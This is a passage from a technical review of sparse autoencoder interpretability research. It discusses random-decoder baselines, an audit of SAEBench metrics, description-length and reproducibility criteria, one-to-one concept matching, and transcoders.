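Guessing also gives 0.5 in probing. With one latent, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the soft-frozen decoder kept 72%. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with JumpReLU SAEs, in another layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" is therefore too strong, but the gaps are small enough that a good probing score alone is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions.

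### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results, and Korznikov and colleagues treat its directions as essentially random. They calculate that the chance that a given feature's direction falls within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but it only rules out a latent whose similarity to the feature is 0.8 or more.

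A latent can still move a long way towards the feature. Let r be its random starting direction and f the direction of a feature, both of length 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, r and f are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1. Its similarity is 0.8 with r, which the rule allows, and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and a similarity of 0.12 was enough for the "short" latent to influence the network's spelling. A soft-frozen direction can therefore carry a great deal of learned information.

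Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The second column below gives the highest similarity that a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, which is √(1 − τ²) for a limit of τ:

| Minimum similarity to random start | Highest possible similarity to feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
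| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

(The frozen row differs slightly from the earlier table. Its directions are uniformly random, while the earlier ones came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.)

On RAVEL, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because cause would be 0 and isolation close to 1. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, and the fully frozen decoder only 0.06. Most of the drop comes in the last step, when the directions become fully frozen. Learned directions seem to matter for editing, but a small learned component is enough. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, trained and frozen SAEs all scored between 0.48 and 0.54, perhaps because the edits there barely worked.

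This is only a partial defence of RAVEL, because a direction with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature still has 64% of its squared length in a random direction, and RAVEL can't distinguish it from a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues also didn't measure how far the soft-frozen directions had moved towards anything meaningful, so 0.6 is only an upper limit on their similarity to a feature.

Probing and automated interpretability barely respond to these limits because they depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, which gave every latent another latent's direction. The SAE's interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and its probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857, while its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Neither interpretability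 nor probing can therefore show that a latent's direction is right. Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, tuned to match the original's L0. It scored 0.694 on interpretability and 0.744 on probing, which is clearly worse than the original but high enough to be mistaken for a weak SAE.

### Replies and further controls

In the original abstract of their paper, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the latest version, they conclude only that the metrics can't certify that features are meaningful, and add that the findings are not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm. The results support this narrower claim much better.

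The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by Shi, Li and colleagues, comes closest to a published reply. It points out that the baselines still have trained thresholds and a trained encoder or decoder, whichever isn't frozen, and that the results depend on the task. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than fully trained SAEs on the GPT-2 Small task studied by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. That task tests whether editing a few latents has the same effect as inserting the activation from a different sentence.

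Another control trains SAEs as usual, but on transformers with random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. The published version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits this finding to "many settings". A plausible reason for the similarity is that even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a latent can respond cleanly to a word without reflecting anything the network has learned.

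The same control gives a very different result when researchers know what the network should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study that tested how well latents from a network trained on chess games could reproduce the state of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85, those trained on a random network scored 0.01, and linear probes scored 0.98. One early layer produced a score of 0.52, although probes found little board information there. That score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, whose positions are easy to guess.

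On ordinary text, simple dictionaries can perform nearly as well as trained SAEs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds one from the matrix that Gemma uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores, with no additional training. In probing, this dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's advantage over chance. The matrix is part of the trained model, so the dictionary is not random, but the result shows that good probing scores don't require dictionary learning.

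Trained SAEs beat random dictionaries on some tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), they led a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity by 0.10–0.13 on biomedical matching tasks, on a scale where 1 means the right match always ranks first. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested features on passages written to fit their names and on passages written for other features' names. Random directions and neurons scored 36–66% on the wrong passages because they are active on almost any text, while SAE latents scored 2–4%. Swapping the names is an easy way to detect a unit that seems to fit its description only because it fires on almost any text.

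### The audit of SAEBench

Chanin, who also led the original study of absorption, audited six of SAEBench's tests: automated interpretability, RAVEL, the erasure tests TPP and SCR, and two versions of probing with few latents. One version of probing uses five datasets and the other uses the 113 collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. The audit sets five requirements for a score:

1. It rises with the true quality of the SAE where that is known.
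2. It improves as the SAE trains.
3. It hardly changes when someone repeats the test on the same SAE.
4. It differs between SAEs by more than it fluctuates between checkpoints of one SAE.
5. It ranks SAEs the same way when minor settings change.

For the third requirement, Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, with a different random seed each time. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 s. With only five runs to estimate s, a difference is reliable at the 95% level if it exceeds

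$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | about 0.04 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

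With ten latents, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself. By the same standard, the frozen decoder's 0.029 deficit in probing is too small to establish from single runs. These thresholds account only for evaluation noise, and retraining the SAE adds further noise.

The standard deviations of RAVEL's two component scores are nearly 20 times as large as that of their average, so the two scores must move in opposite directions. This is presumably because a more aggressive edit changes the target attribute more often but also disturbs more of the other attributes.

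To test whether the scores can separate SAEs that differ only slightly, Chanin then compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance would produce. Four of these measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL and two settings of probing on 113 datasets. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

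Scores also agreed with each other less when the SAEs were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 across four quite different SAEs but only 0.08 across the Matryoshka variants. Reconstruction error was the most dependable measurement because it separated SAEs best in both comparisons, but it also reached 67% on artificial data with almost none of the right directions.

### Why the erasure tests fail

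TPP (targeted probe perturbation) trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It finds the N latents whose removal most damages one profession's probe, sets them to zero, and compares that probe's drop in accuracy with the average drop for the other three. If accuracy falls by 10 percentage points for "surgeon" and by an average of 2 for the others, the score is 0.08.

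SCR (spurious correlation removal) starts with a probe trained on deliberately biased data. Suppose every surgeon in the data is male and every nurse female, so the probe can use gender to predict profession. SCR sets the N latents most strongly associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced data. If the probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, the ablation recovers 14 of the 35 points between the biased and unbiased probes, for a score of 0.40.

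TPP and SCR scores can both fall as an SAE trains, so someone relying on them would stop training early. Chanin tracked two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs over 1.5 billion training tokens. TPP declined in all four at settings that removed 50 or more latents. SCR declined in both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of ten latents.

To test the scores against the truth, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of them form trees in which a child can occur only with its parent. The 35 SAEs covered five designs and seven levels of sparsity. They had 4,096 latents each, so they had room for only the most common quarter of the features. Chanin measured true quality in two ways, by how well the decoder directions match the true features and by how well the latents' firing does. A good score should follow at least one of them. The rank correlations,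 for features within the SAEs' capacity, were:

| | Match in direction | Match in firing |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Automated interpretability and RAVEL are missing because they need real language. Probing does reasonably well, but SAEs with mediocre features can still get near-perfect scores. With 16 latents, almost every SAE exceeds 99% accuracy, while the average similarity of the SAEs' directions to the true ones ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

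TPP with ten latents is uncorrelated with the quality of the directions and has a strong negative correlation with the quality of firing. Oddly, its correlation with quality is higher (0.42) when the target features are too rare for the SAEs to have the capacity to represent them.

SCR with ten latents correlates with SAEs' true quality about as well as probing does, which is evidence in its favor. But Chanin also tested an oracle, a dictionary with the exact directions and values for the 4,096 most common features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three variations of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each test used only five SAEs.

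The audit shows that these scores fail but does not establish why. One likely cause is the fixed number of latents removed. If a clean dictionary has a single latent for gender, SCR still removes ten, and the other nine may carry information that the profession probe uses. A messier dictionary that spreads gender over ten latents avoids this loss, so it can score higher. This would explain both the oracle's poor rank and the reversal at 500 latents. Shi and colleagues point out a further weakness of TPP, which uses the same probe to select the latents and to measure the effect of removing them.

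Chanin recommends against using TPP and SCR to evaluate SAEs, and favours the version of probing with 113 datasets. The analysis of true quality depends on one family of artificial data, in which features are directions by construction, and the training comparisons use one layer of one language model. But the decline during training doesn't depend on the artificial data, and it is enough to rule out TPP with many latents.

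### Consequences for absorption and composition

Part of the evidence that lower absorption brings cleaner control over concepts came from TPP and SCR. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, TPP scores followed absorption but ranged only from 0.004 to 0.037. If the researchers removed ten latents, differences that small would be within the noise of single runs. The SCR gap between the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs (0.117 versus 0.035) is well above the noise, but it is uncertain whether SCR measures the right thing.

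The audit may also explain why TPP and SCR scores were best at different settings when Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso balanced absorption against hedging. If both metrics are unreliable, their results could easily differ.

Shi and colleagues note that RAVEL, which passes the audit, also favours Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench's results. This leaves some evidence that they allow cleaner control. But C²R's lower absorption brought no gain on RAVEL, so the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may come from something other than lower absorption.

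The audit leaves out SAEBench's scores for absorption and for structure among the latents because they diagnose particular faults rather than measure overall quality. It therefore doesn't estimate how much an absorption score varies between repeated tests. Korznikov and colleagues didn't score their baselines on absorption either.

A simple calculation gives the random baseline for composition. In a dictionary of 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, each direction's highest similarity to any other averages about 0.09. Jin and colleagues compared dictionaries of that size on the same model, and the best (lowest) score was C²R's 0.099. A decoder frozen at random directions would therefore have had the best composition score in their comparison.

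## Other criteria for a good set of features

Researchers have proposed other criteria that still treat features as dictionary latents but don't rely on absorption or composition scores. One is how few bits it takes to describe a network's activations using the dictionary. Another is whether separate training runs produce the same latents, and a third is whether latents match human concepts one-to-one.

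### The shortest description

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a way to communicate a network's activations. A sender transmits the decoder once, then the latents' values for every activation, so that a receiver can reconstruct the activations within an agreed margin of error. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and the best SAE within the margin of error is the one with the shortest description length. This is the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

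A compressed file can be short and still be unreadable, so another condition, independent additivity, requires that a reader be able to understand each latent without knowing the values of the others. Ordinary SAEs meet this condition because their decoders add up directions. The condition also lets the sender code each latent separately and add up the bits.

If each active latent's value takes B bits and the dictionary has D latents, the description length per input is at most about

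$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to say which latent is active. A larger dictionary usually allows a lower L0 but makes each active latent more expensive to identify. Minimising this total therefore discourages the extreme case of a separate latent for every input, which minimising L0 alone would favour.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied B by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, though by a smaller margin, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

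They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Small, dense dictionaries learned dots and fragments, while large, sparse ones learned nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

### When the shortest code favours composition

Description length can discourage composition where sparsity encourages it. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have a latent for each, or it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B". The three latents always have a lower L0, but they don't always need fewer bits:

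| | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (together on 1% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A and B strongly correlated (together on 9%) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Coloured shapes are a harder case. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common, so that colour and shape are independent. Each of the six separate latents is active on a third of inputs and takes 0.92 bits to code, while each of the nine combined latents is active on a ninth and takes 0.50 bits.

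| | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per input, each latent coded separately | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| Bits per input, colour and shape coded jointly | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Directions in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |

Coding each latent separately wastes bits because it ignores that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. The waste is greater with six latents, so the nine combined ones take fewer bits to code this way.

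A dictionary of six latents takes fewer bits to describe than a dictionary of nine, but the difference hardly matters with enough data. In 768 dimensions, at 8 bits per number, the three extra directions take 18,432 bits. The nine latents save 0.98 bits per input, so they offset those extra bits after about 19,000 inputs, and SAEs usually train on hundreds of millions.

If the sender codes colour and shape jointly, both dictionaries need 3.17 bits per input, and the smaller one is preferred. But to use this code, the sender must already know which latents represent colours and which represent shapes, and that is part of the structure the SAE was supposed to reveal.

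The same problem affects absorption. In the toy model, where the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, coding each latent independently takes 1.10 bits per input without absorption and 1.01 with it. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a better code for hierarchies, which encodes the child only when the parent is active. The latents then take 0.99 bits without absorption, so absorption no longer helps, but this code also has to include the hierarchy in advance. This dependence on the code may be one reason Bricken and colleagues found that total information didn't track how interpretable their latents seemed.

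Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that efficient dictionaries will often mix concepts. They measure efficiency by L0 and don't count the cost of the dictionary. In a simplified model with perpendicular features of strength 1, they prove that any dictionary of pure, single-feature latents obeys

$$L_0 + \text{squared error} = \text{average number of features present}$$

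For coloured shapes, the right-hand side is 2. Pure latents can represent both colour and shape with an L0 of 2 and no error, or colour alone with an L0 of 1 and an error of 1. The nine combined latents give an L0 of 1 and no error. Purity therefore adds either one active latent or one unit of error.

The size of this drawback depends on how often features occur together in the data. Mencattini and colleagues reason that a valid measure of polysemanticity should reflect the trade-off in real SAEs. They tested common measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly reflected the trade-off, and automated interpretability did worse than much simpler measures.

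### The same latents from every run

If an SAE finds features that the network really has, another SAE that starts from different random weights should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

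Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. Leask and colleagues found much higher agreement on GPT-2, but their dictionaries were smaller and used a different design (ReLU).

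Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason for the mismatch between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed less when more latents were active, whereas absorption is worse when fewer are active. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is too pessimistic and that researchers should make consistency a priority. Without it, they point out, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch. They propose a score that averages the similarity of matched decoder directions $a_i$ and $b_j$ under the best one-to-one pairing of n latents:

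$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{(i,j)} \lvert\cos(a_i, b_j)\rvert$$

Song and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is compatible with the lower figures from Paulo and Belrose, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean 80% of latents are shared. Song and colleagues also ignored the encoder, used 16,000 latents and reported the settings with the highest consistency.

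Results differ on which designs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also found ReLU more stable. At similar sparsity, 81% of ReLU latents reappeared in almost every run, compared with 52% of TopK latents, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%).

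Part of the disagreement may come from which latents each study counts. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids some of this effect by excluding latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a similarity of 0.1 or less.

SAEs with similar benchmark scores can also learn different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and several other SAEBench scores were close to those of the reference with much less data. But by Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B shared only 2% of its latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.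 Absorption didn't improve steadily with more data, and it was often lower in SAEs trained on less data than in the reference.

This experiment varied the amount of data, but the SAEs probably started from the same weights. In two of three published example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance. SAEs trained from different starting weights might match even less.

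### Reproducible and meaningful are different

Testing reproducibility can expose some failures that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high interpretability scores, but few of them reappeared from run to run.

The test would also reject the partly random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. Their soft-frozen directions can have a similarity of at most about 0.6 with a feature. Even if two runs each moved a direction as far towards the same feature as the rule allows, the two directions' similarity would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below 0.7.

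But a latent can be reproducible without being a good unit. The nine coloured-shape latents minimise the sparsity penalty with no reconstruction error, so every run that reaches the lowest loss learns the same nine. Absorption in the toy model is just as repeatable. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, also gives the same result every time, but Cunningham and colleagues, whose work Zhang and Wang review, found its directions less interpretable than SAE latents.

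A latent can also be meaningful without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that shared latents had higher interpretability scores on average, but some latents without a match scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its nearest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

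Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation based on 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. About 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. These unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, and their descriptions were more likely to mention parts of words. Removing them had less effect on reconstruction and on the network's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. With more training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

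The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered roughly the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane but divided it into different directions each time, and a latent there had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim this explains every unstable latent in a real network.

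Song and colleagues give another example of SAEs that match the true features well but agree less between runs. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The SAEs scored 0.95 for their match with the true features but 0.77 for their match between runs. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the first score includes only the 80 best-matching latents and the second includes all 160. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean that an SAE has too many latents, even if it has found every feature.

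### One latent for each concept

Zhang and Wang want explanations to assign credit to units that people understand, so ideally latents and concepts should match one to one. Four criteria follow from this:

- Each latent stands for one concept (monosemanticity).
- Each concept has only one latent (non-redundancy).
- Every concept has a latent (completeness).
- Every latent has a concept (no dead units).

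They add a fifth, that few latents should be active on any input, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms.

Most SAE scores count all latents equally, but some latents contribute far more than others. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{z_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j(x)}$$

In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often account for 7.8% of the total, even though dictionaries have thousands of latents.

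Their test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), ranks latents by average dominance, divides them into quarters and samples from each. A language model describes each sampled latent in at most 15 words. It then uses the description to rank three new passages by the latent's activation, which is high on one, medium on another and low on the third. The score is the share of passage sets ranked in exactly the right order, so random guessing scores about 17%.

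DAME tests whether a description predicts how strongly a latent fires, whereas detection tests only whether it predicts when the latent fires. For 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang compared each correct description with one that swapped medium and high activation. DAME scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases, while tests that measure only whether a latent fires did so in at most 22.

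This should help DAME detect partial absorption. If a latent fires at full strength on most words beginning with S but weakly on "short", the description "starts with S" gives no reason to rank "short" lower. DAME would still usually miss complete absorption, because it mainly uses passages on which the latent fires.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%. The gap was about 6 percentage points for BatchTopK SAEs and 5 for TopK, but was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU. Dominant latents were also more redundant. In the median SAE, those in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (decoder directions with a similarity of at least 0.7) as the average active latent.

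Zhang and Wang conclude that some SAEs are "functionally polysemantic" even though they look monosemantic on existing tests. A gap of 2.3 points is weak evidence for such a strong claim, particularly since a broad concept may be harder to describe in 15 words than a narrow one. Their tests on artificial data help rule out that explanation. They compared each latent with 128 known concepts without using a language model. Dominant latents were significantly less specific to one concept in 71 of 105 SAEs.

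These results also weaken the link between reproducibility and meaning. Song and colleagues found that the similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. The latents that contribute most aren't necessarily the most frequent, but they may well be among the most reproducible without being the most interpretable.

### Where absorption fits

Some of the redundancy comes from what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which several latents add nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder similarity of 0.74. They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only seven times together. Adding either latent's direction to the network's activations had almost the same effect on the output.

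Zhang and Wang distinguish sharding from absorption. They treat absorption as a failure of both non-redundancy and monosemanticity. In the toy model, the child latent represents two concepts, and the parent concept is divided between two latents.

They tested this classification on 246 SAEs by ranking each on redundancy and monosemanticity and multiplying the two ranks. The product's correlation with SAEBench's absorption score was 0.25, which is statistically significant but weak. The two measurements are poorly suited to finding absorption. The redundancy score counts only decoder similarities of at least 0.7, so it can miss cases like "short". The monosemanticity score was SAEBench's automated interpretability score, which rarely tests the cases a latent misses.

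The same analysis casts doubt on RAVEL as a test of clean editing. RAVEL scores had a correlation of 0.97 with how well the SAEs preserved the network's predictions, so for these SAEs they measured little else. SAEs that scored well on completeness tended to score badly on monosemanticity, with a correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 in the smallest dictionaries.

### Is there a fixed list of concepts?

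A one-to-one match requires a list of concepts. If the list contains three colours and three shapes, the six separate latents match it perfectly, while the nine combined latents are both polysemantic and redundant. If the list contains the nine coloured shapes, the nine latents match perfectly. The criteria can't determine which list is right.

Zhang and Wang acknowledge part of this problem. They think researchers could infer a real network's concepts from an SAE, but only if the number of latents was close to the true number of concepts and people could check the concepts at that level of detail. Both conditions are hard to verify, and the first is circular, because researchers would need to know the number of concepts to find the right list and would need that list to confirm the number.

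Some concepts may not be countable. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studies image models with a variant of the SAE that switches whole blocks of directions on or off. Within an active block, the activation can take any position, so a block can represent a quantity that varies continuously. The paper finds that the well-known curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 all respond to different parts of one continuous representation of curves. A dictionary could divide this representation into five directions or fifty, because there is no correct number.

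Fel and colleagues used description length to compare blocks with single directions on the image model DINOv3. Describing the activations took fewer bits with blocks, and the concepts they captured typically had two to four dimensions. On artificial data made from circles, spheres and similar shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93–97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a single TopK latent. This comparison favours blocks, since a circle spans two dimensions and a single direction covers only one.

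Blocks would also explain why some latents change from run to run. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so two SAEs can both divide it correctly along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, which suggests the problem isn't limited to images.

These findings count against a fixed list of single directions but not against a fixed list of blocks. Someone still has to decide how finely to divide each block. Zhang and Wang's definition of an atomic unit leaves the level of detail to the person giving the explanation, so that person must also supply the list of concepts. Researchers can list first letters or the markings of birds, but not concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

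## Decomposing the network's computation instead of its activations

A network's later layers might determine how finely to divide its activity, because they respond to some differences in the activations and not to others. An SAE looks for structure in the activations of one layer without using this information, and some of that structure comes from the data rather than from what the network does with it.

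### The objection to activation-based units

In January 2025, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research made this into a general objection in the post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which give a short description of the activations at one layer, from features of the model, which make the causal chain through the whole network as simple as possible. SAE training searches for features of the activations, and they describe four cases in which these would not be features of the model.

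Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but it treats them as independent. The activations will contain the curve, and an SAE may assign latents to pieces of it, although no later layer uses it. Even when the network uses a curve, it may approximate that curve with 100 directions while the SAE learns 500 different ones.

The third case is composition. If later layers read colour separately from shape, the model's features are colours and shapes rather than the combinations an SAE tends to learn. The activations don't determine which description is right, since another network could have the same activations but read "blue square" as a single unit.

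In the fourth case, a layer computes x² from a number x by adding up several neurons. The post uses ten neurons, but three are enough to show the problem:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$$

This equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3. When x is 3, the neurons' values are (3, 2, 1) and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Later layers receive only this sum, so the only direction that matters is (1, 2, 2). Adding (2, −1, 0) to the neurons' values, for example, would not change the sum. But the values vary in all three dimensions, and an SAE has to reconstruct all of that variation. In a real network, thousands of such computations may overlap. The post warns that the SAE's latents could still look interpretable, because each would fire mostly on inputs relevant to one computation.

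Some commenters replied that researchers can already check whether a network uses a latent by ablating it or steering with it. This would expose a curve that the network ignores, but it works less well for x². Ablating any active neuron changes the weighted sum of the three neurons, so all three pass the test even though later layers use only that sum. A co-author of the post similarly asked how an intervention could distinguish a true feature from a direction that is merely close to it.

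Another commenter thought it hardly mattered whether a network represents "red square" or "red" and "square", since it doesn't use human concepts anyway and a readable translation is useful either way. The author replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which also contain all the information, and wrote that working out the model's features from its later computations "is the whole job of a decomposition".

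A third commenter argued that weights aren't enough either, because nobody can judge whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing what A and B are, and that information comes from the data.

The paper acknowledges that its argument is not conclusive. Its examples are hypothetical, so they show that SAEs can find the wrong units but not how often this happens.

### Transcoders

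One response is to train the dictionary on what a layer does. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An SAE reconstructs activations from themselves, whereas a transcoder, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, takes the MLP's input and reconstructs its output. For an input x and an MLP output y, a TopK transcoder computes

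$$\hat{y} = W_{out}\,\text{TopK}(W_{in}\,x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

and training reduces the squared difference between y and ŷ. Each latent has a direction that it reads from the input (a row of $W_{in}$) and a direction that it writes to the output (a column of $W_{out}$). A good set of latents predicts the layer's output with few of them active, which a computer can measure without human judgement.

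In the x² example, a transcoder no longer has to reconstruct the unused variation among the neurons. But it would still need several latents to build x², and it doesn't solve the problem of the unused curve. If an MLP only rotates the plane in which the curve lies, a transcoder can still assign its latents to pieces of the curve. The post's reply to a commenter who raised this accepted the point and said that ordinary transcoders share several of the problems of SAEs.

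In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared the two methods on a small language model whose true units they knew. They trained it on children's stories, gave each MLP 8,192 neurons, and let only eight fire on each token, so each MLP's output was exactly a sum of eight known directions. The neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss (0.87 compared with 0.61 on an automated interpretability test where guessing gives 0.5).

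They then trained an SAE and a transcoder, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, on one of these MLPs. They matched each neuron's writing direction to the most similar direction in each dictionary. The similarities averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, while random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The SAE did poorly even though the data fit its assumptions exactly.

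The comparison may favor transcoders, because the MLP was a wide, sparse layer of the kind that a transcoder imitates. Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of active latents and tried BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, and the transcoder always did better. But all these versions resemble the sparse MLP more than an ordinary one. A similarity of 0.709 also leaves about half of a direction's squared length unexplained.

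In ordinary language models, whose true units are unknown, transcoders have the better interpretability scores. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both on MLPs. They also tested a skip transcoder, which adds an ordinary matrix from input to output so that the latents don't have to reproduce the linear part of the layer's work. The results for Pythia-160M, with 32 active latents out of about 32,000, were:

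| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Increase in the model's prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

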